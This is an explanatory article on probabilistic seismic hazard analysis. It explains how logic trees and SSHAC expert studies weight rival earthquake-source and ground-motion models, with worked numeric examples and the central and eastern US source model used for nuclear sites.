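# Logic trees and SSHAC expert studies for rival models in seismic hazard analysis

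## What a seismic hazard study calculates and what it does not know

Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) calculates how often ground shaking at a site will exceed any given level. Engineers use it to decide how strong a bridge, dam or nuclear power plant has to be, and governments use it to draw the maps used in building codes. The result is a graph called a hazard curve. Its horizontal axis shows the level of shaking, and its vertical axis shows the annual frequency of exceedance, the expected number of times a year that shaking passes that level. The curve slopes downward because strong shaking is rarer than weak shaking.

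Seismologists disagree about where the faults are, how large their earthquakes can be and how hard the ground will shake, all of which are inputs to the calculation. A study therefore includes the rival models in a logic tree, a diagram in which each branch is an alternative with a numerical weight. Studies for nuclear sites often use the procedures of the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to build the tree. The US government and the electricity industry set up the committee in 1993 after two large American studies reached conflicting results. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), covers both the calculation and the handling of experts.

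### From earthquakes to a hazard curve

PSHA includes every earthquake that could matter to the site, along with how often each occurs. The alternative is to design for the worst earthquake that could strike the site. *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Baker, 2015) argues that there is no such earthquake, because whatever event the designer picks, someone can plausibly propose a larger one, or the same one with stronger shaking.

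It needs two ingredients. A source model (US documents call it the "seismic source characterization", or SSC) is a description of where earthquakes occur, how large they are and how often. It contains faults, and also area sources, which are regions where an earthquake may start anywhere because nobody can tie the local earthquakes to a particular fault. A ground-motion model (GMM) is an equation giving the median shaking, and the scatter around it, for an earthquake of given magnitude and distance. The scatter is large. In the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, instruments between 1 and 3 km from the rupture gave values from 0.15 g to more than 1 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. (Those figures are for the response of a structure that sways once a second.)

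The American engineer C. Allin Cornell joined the two ingredients in a single calculation. Cornell (1968), in *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis*, worked it out for earthquakes at a point, along a line and over an area. He owed part of it to the Mexican engineer Luis Esteva, who, as McGuire, Corotis and Baecher (2010), in *C. Allin Cornell*, record, contributed the models of earthquake occurrence and ground motion. In present-day notation the hazard integral is:

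λ(a) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∫∫ P(A > a | m, r) fᵢ(m) fᵢ(r) dr dm

It is easiest to take from the inside out.

- P(A > a | m, r) is the chance that the shaking A exceeds the level a in an earthquake of magnitude m at distance r. It comes from the ground-motion model.
- fᵢ(m) is the relative frequency of different magnitudes on source i. Commonly each step of one magnitude unit makes earthquakes about ten times rarer. On a source that follows this rule between magnitudes 5 and 8, nine in ten earthquakes fall below 6.
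- fᵢ(r) is the relative frequency of different distances from the site, which follows from the geometry. If earthquakes are equally likely anywhere within 100 km, only 1% of them start within 10 km. (For long ruptures the distance also depends on the magnitude, and analysts then use a joint distribution.)
- νᵢ is the number of earthquakes a year on source i above some minimum magnitude, often 5, below which engineers expect no serious damage.

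The double integral averages the chance of exceedance over every combination of magnitude and distance. Multiplying by νᵢ turns that average into a yearly rate, and summing over all the sources gives λ(a), the annual frequency of exceedance for the level a.

For example, Baker uses an old and very simple ground-motion model that puts the median peak acceleration at about 0.10 g for a magnitude 5 earthquake 10 km from the site. A shaking level of 0.3 g is three times the median, but the scatter is wide enough that about 3% of such earthquakes exceed it. If the source produces 0.02 of these earthquakes a year, or one every fifty years, the annual frequency of exceeding 0.3 g is 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006, or roughly once in 1,700 years. Cornell's 1968 version of the calculation had no scatter term, so each magnitude and distance gave exactly one value of shaking. Without the scatter, the calculated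 frequency of exceeding 0.3 g from this source would be zero.

Repeating the multiplication at other levels traces out the curve for this source:

| Peak acceleration | Chance of exceedance in one earthquake | Annual frequency of exceedance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 g | 12% | 0.0025 |
| 0.30 g | 3% | 0.0006 |
| 0.45 g | 0.5% | 0.0001 |
| 0.60 g | 0.1% | 0.00002 |

Most sites have more than one earthquake source, and the yearly frequency of exceeding a given level of shaking is the sum of the frequencies from each source. In Baker's example there are two faults. Fault A, 10 km away, produces a magnitude 6.5 earthquake once a century on average, and half of these shake the site at more than 0.38 g, which gives a frequency of 0.005 a year. Fault B, 20 km away, produces a magnitude 7.5 earthquake once in 500 years, and about 76% of these exceed the same level, which adds 0.0015, for a total of 0.0065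 a year. The source that matters more depends on the level of shaking, since the two faults contribute almost equally at 1 g, and the rarer, larger earthquakes on Fault B contribute more beyond about 1.5 g.

### Ten thousand years of shaking, a century or two of records

How far down the curve an engineer has to go depends on the structure. In an example from the National Academies Press, US bridge designers have worked with shaking that has a 7% chance of exceedance in 75 years, or about 1 in 1,000 a year. Nuclear studies go down to about 1 in 10,000 a year and lower. The difference matters when many plants run for decades. In the 1980s, nuclear plants were operating at 69 sites in the eastern United States. If each site ran for sixty years with plants designed to the bridge standard, we would expect shaking to exceed the design level about four times across all the sites. That would not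 necessarily damage a reactor, because engineers build in margin, but they would not want to rely on that margin so often. At 1 in 10,000, the expected number is 0.4.

Baker remarks that someone who watched a site for thousands of years could get the whole hazard curve by observation. Counting even ten exceedances of a level of shaking with a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of being exceeded would take about 100,000 years. Seismometers have existed for little more than a century, and written records in much of America go back only a few hundred years.

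A short record can also mislead. Geologists writing for the US Geological Survey (USGS) noted that Utah had had no earthquake above magnitude 7 since settlement. The landscape along the Wasatch fault nonetheless shows that large earthquakes have broken it repeatedly in the last 10,000 years. Anyone relying on the historical catalogue alone would have left them out. Geology helps because, as Youngs and Coppersmith (1985) point out, the rate at which the two sides of a fault slip past each other reflects several cycles of large earthquakes, which the historical record does not. But somebody has to interpret the geological evidence, and many faults have little of it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts that a significant level of expert judgment is unavoidable in the foreword to its *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018). Critics, including Stark and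 Geller (2016), object that nobody has ever validated PSHA by objective testing.

### One curve or many

A hazard study treats two kinds of uncertainty differently. Aleatory variability is the event-to-event scatter that a given model treats as random, such as the magnitude of the next earthquake, where on the fault it starts, and whether the shaking is above or below the median. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model or parameter value is right. The terms are ugly, and colleagues complained about them. McGuire and colleagues recall that Cornell pressed for them anyway because engineers had used "randomness" and "uncertainty" so loosely that neither word still had a definite meaning.

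Aleatory variability is part of the integral and shapes a single hazard curve, while epistemic uncertainty produces many curves. In the table above, aleatory variability is the reason the curve reaches 0.45 g when the median is 0.10 g. To see the effect of epistemic uncertainty, suppose one seismologist thinks the source yields 0.02 earthquakes a year and another thinks 0.01. Each rate gives its own curve. The 1-in-10,000 shaking is 0.45 g on the first and about 0.39 g on the second, and the integration cannot determine which is right. A study with many such disagreements produces a family of curves, and analysts report percentiles across it. Budnitz and colleagues explain that the 85th-percentile curve is the one the analysts are 85% confident lies above the true curve.

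They also consider what would happen if several thousand years of earthquake records and recordings at the site became available. The epistemic uncertainty would almost disappear and the family of curves would merge into one, but next year's strongest shaking would be as unpredictable as before.

Budnitz and colleagues call the division between aleatory variability and epistemic uncertainty somewhat arbitrary. What counts as aleatory depends on the model. A typical ground-motion model describes an earthquake by its magnitude, its distance and a few other numbers, though a real rupture is a complicated process and the waves then cross complicated rock. Everything the model leaves out shows up as scatter. If a modeller adds a term for an effect that used to be part of the scatter, the scatter shrinks, but the right value for the new term is uncertain, so some aleatory variability has become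 epistemic uncertainty.

This distinction affects what experts must be asked, as a study of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant showed. The analysts asked experts at what internal pressure the reactor's containment building would fail, and the experts spread their weights over five pressures. The reviewers then found that the experts had understood the question differently. A weight could mean the probability that a given pressure was the true failure pressure, or the fraction of cases in which the building would fail at that pressure. The group eventually judged the random part small and dropped it. Budnitz and colleagues note that the experts would have had to answer a different question if the group had kept it.

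Veneziano argued in 1994 that the distinction is ambiguous for geological hazards and that only the total uncertainty matters for a decision. He has a point, and the committee concedes part of it. A user who wants only the mean hazard, the weighted average of all the curves, gets the same answer however the study divides the uncertainty, provided that it leaves nothing out. The division changes the spread between the curves but not their average. The committee defends the distinction mainly because having to ask which assumptions could be wrong, and what the alternatives are, makes analysts look harder at their models. That seems right, and it matters most to users who look at the spread as well as the mean.

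### Faults add, rival models do not

A seismic hazard study adds together the contributions of different faults, but it weights rival descriptions of the same fault. This rule is the most important one for what follows, and it is easy to get wrong.

Faults A and B are both out there, and either can rupture in any year without stopping the other. Their frequencies add for the reason that Cornell gave in 1968: if independent sources each produce events at random at a steady rate, the combined rate is the sum of the separate rates. Now suppose that geologists disagree about Fault A. Some think it ruptures once in 100 years and others once in 200. Both cannot be true. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the figures for 0.38 g work out as follows:

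- If the shorter interval is right, the site's annual frequency is 0.0050 from Fault A plus 0.0015 from Fault B, or 0.0065.
- If the longer interval is right, Fault A contributes 0.0025 and the total is 0.0040.
- The mean hazard is 0.6 × 0.0065 + 0.4 × 0.0040 = 0.0055.

Adding the two versions of Fault A would give 0.0090, because the same fault would be counted twice. The opposite mistake is to treat the two faults as alternatives and give each a weight of one half. That gives about 0.0033, half of the correct total for the original pair, as though an earthquake on one fault ruled out earthquakes on the other. If two descriptions can both be true, they belong in the sum; otherwise, they are separate branches of the logic tree.

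Some cases need both operations. Geologists may suspect that a fault exists but be unsure whether it is still active. "Active" and "dead" are alternatives, so each gets a branch and a weight. The fault's contribution is added to those of the other faults on the "active" branch and is zero on the "dead" branch. If a fault produces some earthquakes of magnitude 6 and some of magnitude 7, the distribution of magnitudes goes inside the integral as fᵢ(m). Doubt about whether the fault could ever produce a magnitude 8 is doubt about the model, so analysts represent it with branches.

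### Where the logic tree came from

Cornell's original method had no branches. It used the seismologist's best estimate of each input to produce one answer. In his worked example, a site has two faults in the region. Nobody had recorded an earthquake on the nearer fault, but the engineer in the example gave it a similar level of activity to the other because their geology was similar. Cornell's tabulated contributions attribute about 40% of the annual frequency of exceedance for peak acceleration to this nearer fault. Had the engineer judged it inactive, the calculated frequency would have been about 40% lower, and a reader could not have told from the final answer that the judgment had been a close one.

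Budnitz and colleagues credit a 1981 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with the first systematic use of differing expert interpretations across a region. The logic tree followed within a few years, though accounts differ on who introduced it. The documentation of OpenQuake, a software package for hazard calculations, credits Kulkarni and colleagues in 1984, while Musson, in *Joint solution of seismicity parameters for seismic source zones*, credits Coppersmith and Youngs in 1986. The 1984 paper has the stronger claim because it is earlier, but Youngs and Coppersmith co-wrote it with Kulkarni, so the disagreement matters little.

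Logic trees are now a standard part of PSHA. Bommer and Scherbaum write in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that the purpose of a logic tree is to capture and quantify the epistemic uncertainty in the inputs, so that analysts can estimate the uncertainty in the hazard. They also warn that there are many ways to set one up badly.

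## Building a logic tree and calculating with it

The disagreement over whether Fault A ruptures every 100 years or every 200 makes a small logic tree with one uncertain choice and two answers. Real studies have many such choices, because experts who disagree about how often a fault ruptures usually also disagree about how large its earthquakes are and how hard they shake the site. A study's tree lists every combination of answers and gives each one a weight.

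### Nodes, branches and paths

Each node represents an uncertain choice, and the weights of its branches sum to one. A path runs from the root to a tip, taking one branch at each node along the way, so it specifies every input to the hazard integral. Analysts compute the integral once per path, producing one hazard curve for each.

The weight of a path is the product of the branch weights along it:

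W = w(b₁) × w(b₂ | b₁) × w(b₃ | b₁, b₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given". It is needed because the weights at a node can depend on earlier branches. Suppose geologists give a weight of 0.6 to a fault being active and 0.4 to it being inactive. If it is active, they give 0.7 to a largest earthquake of magnitude 6.5 and 0.3 to one of magnitude 7. An inactive fault needs no magnitude, so the magnitude node exists only on the active branch. The tree therefore has three paths, with weights of 0.42, 0.18 and 0.40, which sum to one.

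The mean hazard at a shaking level a is then the sum over all the paths:

mean λ(a) = Σₖ Wₖ λₖ(a)

where Wₖ is the weight of path k and λₖ(a) is the annual frequency of exceedance on that path.

The order of the nodes does not affect the answer if none depends on another. When one node depends on another, it is easiest to put the dependent node second. An analyst could reverse the order, but would then need a different set of conditional weights. In the example, a geologist would have to judge how likely the fault is to be active given the size of its largest earthquake, which is a strange question when the fault may be inactive.

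In OpenQuake, the first level of the source tree holds one or more complete source models, and later levels change their details, such as the largest magnitude. By default, each new set of branches attaches to every branch before it, so the number of paths multiplies. Users can also attach a set only to chosen branches. One example in the OpenQuake user guide has two source models, with three versions of some extra sources for one model and two for the other, which makes 3 + 2 = 5 paths. Attaching both sets to both models would make 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 paths.

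### An example with nine paths

Take an invented site with a single earthquake source and two nodes. The first node is the number of earthquakes a year: 0.01, 0.02 or 0.04, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The second is the ground-motion model. Under model A, one earthquake in 100 shakes the site at more than 0.3 g. Under model B it is 3 in 100, and under model C it is 10 in 100. The models have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, whatever the rate. (These chances already include the aleatory scatter.)

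On each path, the annual frequency of exceeding 0.3 g is the earthquake rate times the chance of exceedance. The table lists the nine paths from the lowest frequency to the highest.

| Earthquakes a year | Model | Annual frequency of exceeding 0.3 g | Path weight | Running total of weight | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | A | 0.0001 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2% |
| 0.02 | A | 0.0002 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 5% |
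| 0.01 | B | 0.0003 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 3% |
| 0.04 | A | 0.0004 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 8% |
| 0.02 | B | 0.0006 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 9% |
| 0.01 | C | 0.0010 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 8% |
| 0.04 | B | 0.0012 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 14% |
| 0.02 | C | 0.0020 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 20% |
| 0.04 | C | 0.0040 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 31% |

Multiplying each frequency by its path weight and adding the results gives a mean of 0.00078, or about once in 1,300 years. The median is the frequency at which the running total of weight passes 0.5, which here is 0.0004, or once in 2,500 years. Other fractiles work the same way. The 84th percentile is 0.0012, where the running total passes 0.84.

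A full study repeats this at every level of shaking. The median curve joins the medians at each level. It may not match the curve of any single path, because the paths' ranking can change from one level to the next. For a nuclear site, the NRC asks in its guidelines for the mean curve and the 5th, 15th, 50th, 85th and 95th percentile curves.

The mean is much easier to calculate than the fractiles. Here we can multiply the average rate, 0.023, by the average chance of exceedance, 0.034, to get 0.00078 without using the nine paths. This shortcut works because the model weights are the same at every rate. The median has no such shortcut and requires the whole sorted list.

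### Why the mean is higher than the median

In the example, the mean frequency is almost twice the median, and paths with frequencies below the mean have 71% of the weight. The two paths with the highest frequencies have only 14% of the weight but contribute 51% of the mean.

This happens because an annual frequency cannot fall below zero but can be many times the median. The lowest path is only 0.0003 below the median, while the highest is 0.0036 above it. If the frequency on the highest path doubled, the mean would rise by 31% and the median would not change. If the frequency on the lowest path fell to zero, the mean would fall by 2%. So an error on a high branch affects the mean far more than the same percentage error on a low one.

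Seismic uncertainties tend to multiply in this way, since the hazard is a rate times a chance, and experts often disagree about each by some factor. When many uncertain factors multiply together, the logarithm of the result is roughly normal. If it is exactly normal, with standard deviation σ in natural logarithms, then:

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

With σ = 1, about two thirds of the weight lies within a factor of 2.7 of the median, and the mean is 1.65 times the median. With σ = 2, the mean is 7.4 times the median, and 84% of the weight lies below the mean. Greater uncertainty therefore raises the mean hazard even if the median stays the same.

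### Near-copies and missing branches

The branches at a node have to be mutually exclusive, meaning that choosing one rules out the others, and collectively exhaustive, meaning that together they include every possibility. The calculation depends on this because it treats the weights as probabilities that divide up all the possibilities without overlap. OpenQuake's documentation describes general agreement on this rule, although Bommer and Scherbaum question whether real trees can satisfy it.

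Near-copies of a model break the rule that branches must be mutually exclusive. Suppose the developers of model C publish a lightly revised version, C2, which also gives a 10% chance of exceeding 0.3 g. The analysts add it to the tree with the same weight as C, 0.2, and scale all the weights down so they sum to one. Together, C and C2 now have a third of the weight, whereas C alone had a fifth. The mean rises from 0.00078 to 0.00104 and the median from 0.0004 to 0.0006, even though there is no new evidence about earthquakes. If the analysts had instead split C's weight between the two versions, 0.1 each, the mean and median would not have changed.

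Duplicates do no harm as long as they split a single weight among them. They often arise by accident in large calculations. The OpenQuake guide describes a tree with three ground-motion models for one type of region and two for another, where the site has no earthquake sources in the first region. The tree has six paths but only two different results, each appearing three times. The weights of the three copies add up to the right total, so the duplicates only waste computing time.

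Missing branches violate the requirement that the branches be exhaustive, and they are harder to spot because the weights can sum to one whatever the analysts have left out. If nobody had thought of model C, and its weight had been divided between A and B in proportion to their own, A and B would have weights of 0.625 and 0.375. The mean would then drop to 0.00040, about half its former value. OpenQuake's documentation describes exhaustiveness as the more difficult requirement because it presumes comprehensive knowledge of the uncertainty, which nobody can take for granted.

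The NRC guidelines tell experts to leave out interpretations they find indefensible, rather than keep them at a low weight for the sake of inclusiveness. One reason may be that a path with a low weight can still have a large effect on the mean. In the example, the path with a weight of 0.06 supplies nearly a third of it.

### Nodes that depend on each other

Multiplying unconditional weights is right only if the answer at one node tells us nothing about the answer at another. A common case where it does involves the rule for how earthquake numbers fall off with magnitude:

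log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or larger, a sets the overall level of activity, and b sets how quickly N falls as M increases. Musson counts a, b and the largest possible magnitude as the three key parameters for how often earthquakes recur.

Suppose the catalogue shows about one earthquake a year of magnitude 4 or larger, and seismologists cannot decide whether b is 0.9 or 1.1. To match the catalogue, a has to be 3.6 if b is 0.9, and 4.4 if b is 1.1. An analyst who gives a and b separate nodes, with equal weights everywhere, gets four combinations:

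| a | b | Magnitude 4 or larger, a year | Magnitude 6 or larger, a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.016 |
| 4.4 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 4.4 | 0.9 | 6.3 | 0.100 |
| 3.6 | 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.001 |

Two of these combinations disagree with the catalogue by a factor of more than six. They also dominate the average rate of magnitude 6 earthquakes, which is 0.031 a year over all four combinations but 0.011 over the two that fit the data. A reviewer who looked only at the individual branches would find nothing wrong, because every value of a and every value of b is reasonable.

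The same problem can arise between the source model and the ground-motion model. Suppose seismologists may have overestimated the magnitudes of past earthquakes. Overestimates would make earthquakes above any given magnitude look too common. They could also make the shaking at a given magnitude look too weak, because the recorded shaking came from smaller earthquakes than the analysts believed. High rates would then tend to go with low-shaking models. In the nine-path example, pairing high rates with low-shaking models as far as the weights allow lowers the mean to 0.00051, while pairing high rates with high-shaking models raises it to 0.00111. Both pairings keep each branch's original total weight.

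Dependence between separate faults has a different effect, because their contributions add. For example, two faults might each produce shaking above a given level either 0.001 or 0.003 times a year, with equal weights on the two rates. If the two uncertainties are independent, the total is 0.002, 0.004 or 0.006, with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼. If both depend on the same unresolved question, the total is 0.002 or 0.006, with weights of ½ each. The mean is 0.004 either way, but assuming independence makes the spread too narrow when the faults share the question. If dozens of such faults were treated as independent, most of the spread would average out and the fractiles would be much too close together.

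Analysts can handle dependence by using conditional weights or by putting the linked quantities on the same branch. OpenQuake takes the second approach for a and b, so a user who replaces their values has to supply them as a pair. The software can also add a group of sources to a model as a block, with a different version of the block on each branch, so that linked assumptions change together.

### Turning a continuous distribution into a few branches

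Some nodes are a choice between separate ideas, such as whether a fault is active or dead. Others are uncertain numbers that could take any value in a range, such as the largest magnitude a fault can produce, and analysts have to replace the range with a handful of values. Kaplan (1981), in *On The Method of Discrete Probability Distributions in Risk and Reliability Calculations*, argued for replacing single numbers with probability distributions in risk calculations, and noted that practical calculations have to be discretised or cut off anyway.

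For a normal distribution there is a neat solution with three branches:

- the mean, with a weight of 2/3
- the mean plus 1.73 standard deviations, with a weight of 1/6
- the mean minus 1.73 standard deviations, with a weight of 1/6

The two outer branches, each with weight 1/6, lie exactly √3 standard deviations from the central one. They balance around it, so the mean is right, and the variance is right because 2 × 1/6 × (√3)² = 1, in units of the squared standard deviation. If geologists put the largest magnitude at 7.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the branches are 6.48, 7.00 and 7.52.

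This is a case of Gaussian quadrature, which Miller and Rice applied to the problem in 1983. Hammond and Bickel (2013) explain in *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions* that n well-chosen points can match 2n moments of a distribution, counting the requirement that the weights sum to one. Moments are averages of powers of the quantity, and the mean and variance come from the first two. Hammond and Bickel also compare simpler rules that use fixed percentiles. The last column below gives the share of a normal distribution's variance that each rule keeps.

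| Rule | Percentiles | Weights | Variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian quadrature | 4.2, 50, 95.8 | 0.167, 0.667, 0.167 | 100% |
| Extended Pearson–Tukey | 5, 50, 95 | 0.185, 0.630, 0.185 | 100% |
| Extended Swanson–Megill | 10, 50, 90 | 0.300, 0.400, 0.300 | 99% |
| McNamee–Celona | 10, 50, 90 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 | 82% |

An intuitive alternative is to cut the distribution into slices and use the average of each slice as a branch. Miller and Rice showed that this always understates the variance, because replacing a slice by its average throws away the spread inside the slice. Cutting a normal distribution into the bottom quarter, the middle half and the top quarter loses about 19% of the variance.

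The loss of variance matters because the mean hazard depends on the spread. If the logarithm of a frequency is normal with σ = 1, the true mean is 1.65 times the median. The three Gaussian branches give a ratio of 1.64, the McNamee–Celona rule gives 1.47, and a single best estimate gives 1. With σ = 2, however, the true ratio is 7.4 and the Gaussian branches give only 6.0, because much of the mean comes from values above the highest branch. For the same reason, three branches give poor estimates of extreme fractiles.

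An analyst therefore has to choose the values and weights together. Bommer (2012), in *Challenges of Building Logic Trees for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, says that they must together represent the underlying continuous distribution. If an analyst moves the outer branches from 1.73 to 2 standard deviations without changing the weights, the variance rises by a third.

### Running every path, or a sample of them

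Software can calculate every path of a small tree. OpenQuake's documentation recommends this for trees with at most a few tens of end branches. That limit seems cautious, since a demonstration in its user guide runs all 324 paths of a tree with two sources. To find the fractiles, the software sorts the results at each shaking level, adds up the weights in the same order and interpolates. In the nine-path example, interpolation would put the median at about 0.00034 instead of 0.0004. With so few paths, the choice of method visibly affects the median, though neither value is wrong.

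The number of paths grows quickly as nodes are added. Ten nodes with three branches each make 59,049 paths, and the NRC reports that PEGASOS, a study of Swiss nuclear sites, ended up with 10²⁶. No computer can run that many one by one, so analysts either reduce the tree or sample from it.

To sample a path, OpenQuake draws a random number between 0 and 1 at each node. In the nine-path example, a number below 0.5 would select model A, one between 0.5 and 0.8 model B, and anything higher model C. Because branches with more weight are drawn more often, the sampled paths count equally in the mean and the fractiles. Weighting them again would apply the weights twice and, in the example, lower the mean to about 0.00055. OpenQuake also lets users draw branches without regard to the weights and apply the weights afterwards.

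Plain random sampling is noisy. The user guide gives a tree with six paths and draws 100 samples. One path came up 13 times instead of the expected 8, and another came up 26 times instead of 30. With Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the random numbers evenly over the range, the counts were 8 and 31.

The noise is greatest when a few unlikely paths contribute most of the mean. In the nine-path example, the typical error in the mean from 100 plain random samples is about 12%, largely because the number of times the highest path is drawn varies so much from run to run. Reducing the error to 1% would take about 15,000 samples.

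## Choosing branches for earthquake sources

The branches of a source model concern where earthquakes start, how large they can be, how often they happen and whether the large ones recur regularly. Geologists can answer these questions much better in some regions than in others. In California they have mapped about 350 faults. East of the Rocky Mountains they know where many earthquakes occurred but almost never which faults caused them.

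The best-documented tree for the harder case is in the NRC's *Central and Eastern United States Seismic Source Characterization for Nuclear Facilities* (2012). The NRC, the US Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body of the electricity industry, sponsored the project. It ran from April 2008 to December 2011, as EPRI's *Executive Summary* records, and its model replaced two regional models from the 1980s. The project was a Level 3 study, the second most demanding of the four SSHAC levels. EPRI's *SSHAC Level 3 Assessment Process and Implementation* explains that in such a study a Technical Integration (TI) team questions the proponents of rival models, then builds the tree and takes responsibility for its weights. Nuclear companies still use the model, usually with local updates, according to *Should the CEUS SSC Model Be Updated?*, a conference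 abstract written about 14 years after the model came out.

### Where earthquakes start

If geologists know of an active fault, they can put it in the model. The eastern model has only a few clear cases, such as the Meers fault in Oklahoma and the Cheraw fault in Colorado. Elsewhere the team drew zones and used past earthquakes to estimate how the rate varies inside them. It divided each zone into cells a quarter or half a degree across and smoothed the rates between neighbouring cells.

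This assumes that large earthquakes will happen where small ones do. EPRI's *SSC Model* cites studies in which the pattern of small earthquakes stayed fairly stable over time, but there are too few large earthquakes to test whether they follow the same pattern. EPRI calls the relationship between the two "enigmatic". Charlevoix in Quebec and New Madrid on the Mississippi have had both large earthquakes and many small ones. Eastern Tennessee has a dense cluster of small and moderate earthquakes but no large one on record. Charleston, South Carolina, had a large earthquake in 1886, yet the small earthquakes there would not have distinguished it from other places.

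Even the earthquakes at New Madrid have two possible interpretations. RMS, a firm that models catastrophe losses, notes that some seismologists regard today's earthquakes there as aftershocks of the great sequence of 1811–1812. If they are right, the small earthquakes show where the last large ones were but may be a poor guide to the next.

### How large they can be

The largest possible earthquake in a zone has usually not happened since records began. The team's main method therefore starts with the largest earthquakes in geologically similar regions around the world, which give a prior distribution for the maximum magnitude. It then adjusts the prior using the zone's own record. A proposed maximum m gets zero likelihood if a larger earthquake has already occurred. Otherwise its likelihood is proportional to:

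L(m) = [1 − 10^(−b(m − m₀))]^(−N)

Here N is the number of recorded earthquakes above a minimum magnitude m₀, and b is the slope that relates earthquake numbers to magnitude. Suppose b is 1, m₀ is 5 and the largest recorded earthquake is magnitude 6. A maximum of 6 then fits the record 1.2 times as well as a maximum of 8 if there are two recorded earthquakes, and 2.8 times as well if there are ten. Most zones have few earthquakes, so the estimated maximum depends mostly on the prior, and experts can disagree about which regions are similar enough to include in the prior.

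EPRI also acknowledges that the prior may be too high, because the worldwide data include earthquakes from places like New Madrid, which are separate sources in the model. The team's second method, from Kijko (2004), avoids this problem by using only the zone's own earthquakes, but its results are unstable when the zone has few. The team used both methods and weighted them zone by zone. For the large Midcontinent zone, the five maximum-magnitude branches range from 5.6 to 8.0.

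This range has little effect on the hazard for ordinary buildings but can matter a great deal at the much lower annual frequencies that nuclear engineers use. *Updated Mmax Distributions for Seismic Hazard Analyses of Nuclear Facilities* finds that adding earthquakes since 2008 shifts the distribution slightly downward in many zones.

### How often they happen, and whether they keep a schedule

The rate of small and moderate earthquakes comes from the catalogue. For large ones, geologists look for older evidence, mostly sand that strong shaking forced up through wet ground. They have to infer each earthquake's size and location from its effects, and they may have missed some earthquakes.

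The choice of record can change the rate enormously. EPRI's *CEUS SSC Model Hazard Input Document (HID)* gives three estimates for large earthquakes at Charlevoix:

| Evidence | Weight | Central rate |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes of 1663 and 1870 | 0.2 | once in 240 years |
| Three earthquakes in 6,000–7,000 years | 0.6 | once in 1,750 years |
| Four earthquakes in about 10,000 years | 0.2 | once in 2,100 years |

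Each estimate has its own spread of rates. The historical pair has a fifth of the weight but contributes about two thirds of the mean rate across all of them.

Source models also differ on the timing of large earthquakes. In a Poisson model, the chance of a large earthquake is the same every year, however long ago the last one was. In a renewal model, strain builds up steadily on a fault, so the chance is low just after a large earthquake and rises later. Large earthquakes may also come in clusters, with long quiet periods between them. Geologists need many dated earthquakes on the same source to tell these patterns apart, but they seldom have more than four or five.

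### The top of the eastern tree

The first node of the master tree has two branches. The "Mmax zones" branch, with a weight of 0.4, has boundaries only where the maximum magnitude might differ. The "seismotectonic zones" branch, with a weight of 0.6, divides the region into a dozen zones by geology. Each zone can have its own depth of faulting, direction of rupture and style of faulting, all of which affect the shaking at a site. EPRI describes the difference in weights as a slight preference. Its *Conceptual Seismic Source Characterization Framework* explains that the seismotectonic approach lets the model include more relevant information about future earthquakes, although many of the details are uncertain.

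The next node on the Mmax branch is whether to divide the region at all. Earlier work had suggested that crust that was once stretched could have larger earthquakes. The team compared stretched and unstretched regions worldwide and got a p-value of 0.99. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups were the same. The team then noticed that the larger earthquakes tended to be in crust stretched during the Mesozoic era or later, roughly the last 250 million years. Regrouping the regions on that basis lowered the p-value to 0.46, revising the ages lowered it to 0.31, and removing regions with sparse or unclear data lowered it to 0.09.

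The team gave a weight of 0.6 to dividing the region and 0.4 to leaving it whole, because it judged the difference only marginally significant. Even 0.6 may be too high. The team chose the grouping after looking at the data and refined it in several steps, so a final p-value of 0.09 is weaker evidence than it would be from a single planned test. Vanneste and colleagues (2016) raise the more basic possibility that all such regions share one maximum and only appear to differ because the records are short. The choice matters because the two priors have mean maximum magnitudes of 7.35 and 6.70. If the region is divided, another node sets the boundary, with a weight of 0.8 on a narrow area of young stretching and 0.2 on a wide one. EPRI says the narrow version has stronger technical support.

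The team also considered a branch with no zones, which would have smoothed prehistoric and recorded earthquakes together. It dropped this branch because smoothing requires knowing how complete the record is, and geologists have searched some areas thoroughly for signs of prehistoric earthquakes and others not at all.

### Repeated large earthquakes at New Madrid

Both master branches include the same ten sources of repeated large earthquakes, which are places with evidence of more than one earthquake of magnitude 6.5 or above. The evidence for these sources does not depend on how the zones are drawn. The model adds the hazard from these sources to the hazard from the zones.

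New Madrid has three main faults in the model, and sequences of large earthquakes struck there in about 900, about 1450 and 1811–1812. The first node of its tree is whether that cluster is still going on:

- Still in the cluster: 0.9
- Out of the cluster, with no large earthquakes: 0.05
- Out of the cluster, with large earthquakes at a lower rate on one fault, the Reelfoot Thrust: 0.05

EPRI considers roughly the next 50 years, the approximate lifetime of a nuclear facility. One argument that the cluster has ended is that satellite positioning shows little ground deformation. An independent panel concluded in 2011 that this was not enough to rule out future large earthquakes. With the model's own rates, lowering the weight from 0.9 to 0.5 and splitting the rest equally as before would reduce the mean rate by about 40%.

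Magnitude is uncertain even for the earthquakes of 1811–1812, which people witnessed. The tree has six branches, and each sets the magnitudes for all three faults together. On the southern fault, the magnitudes range from 6.7 to 7.9. Within each branch, the magnitude of an individual earthquake can also vary by a quarter of a unit either way to account for aleatory variability.

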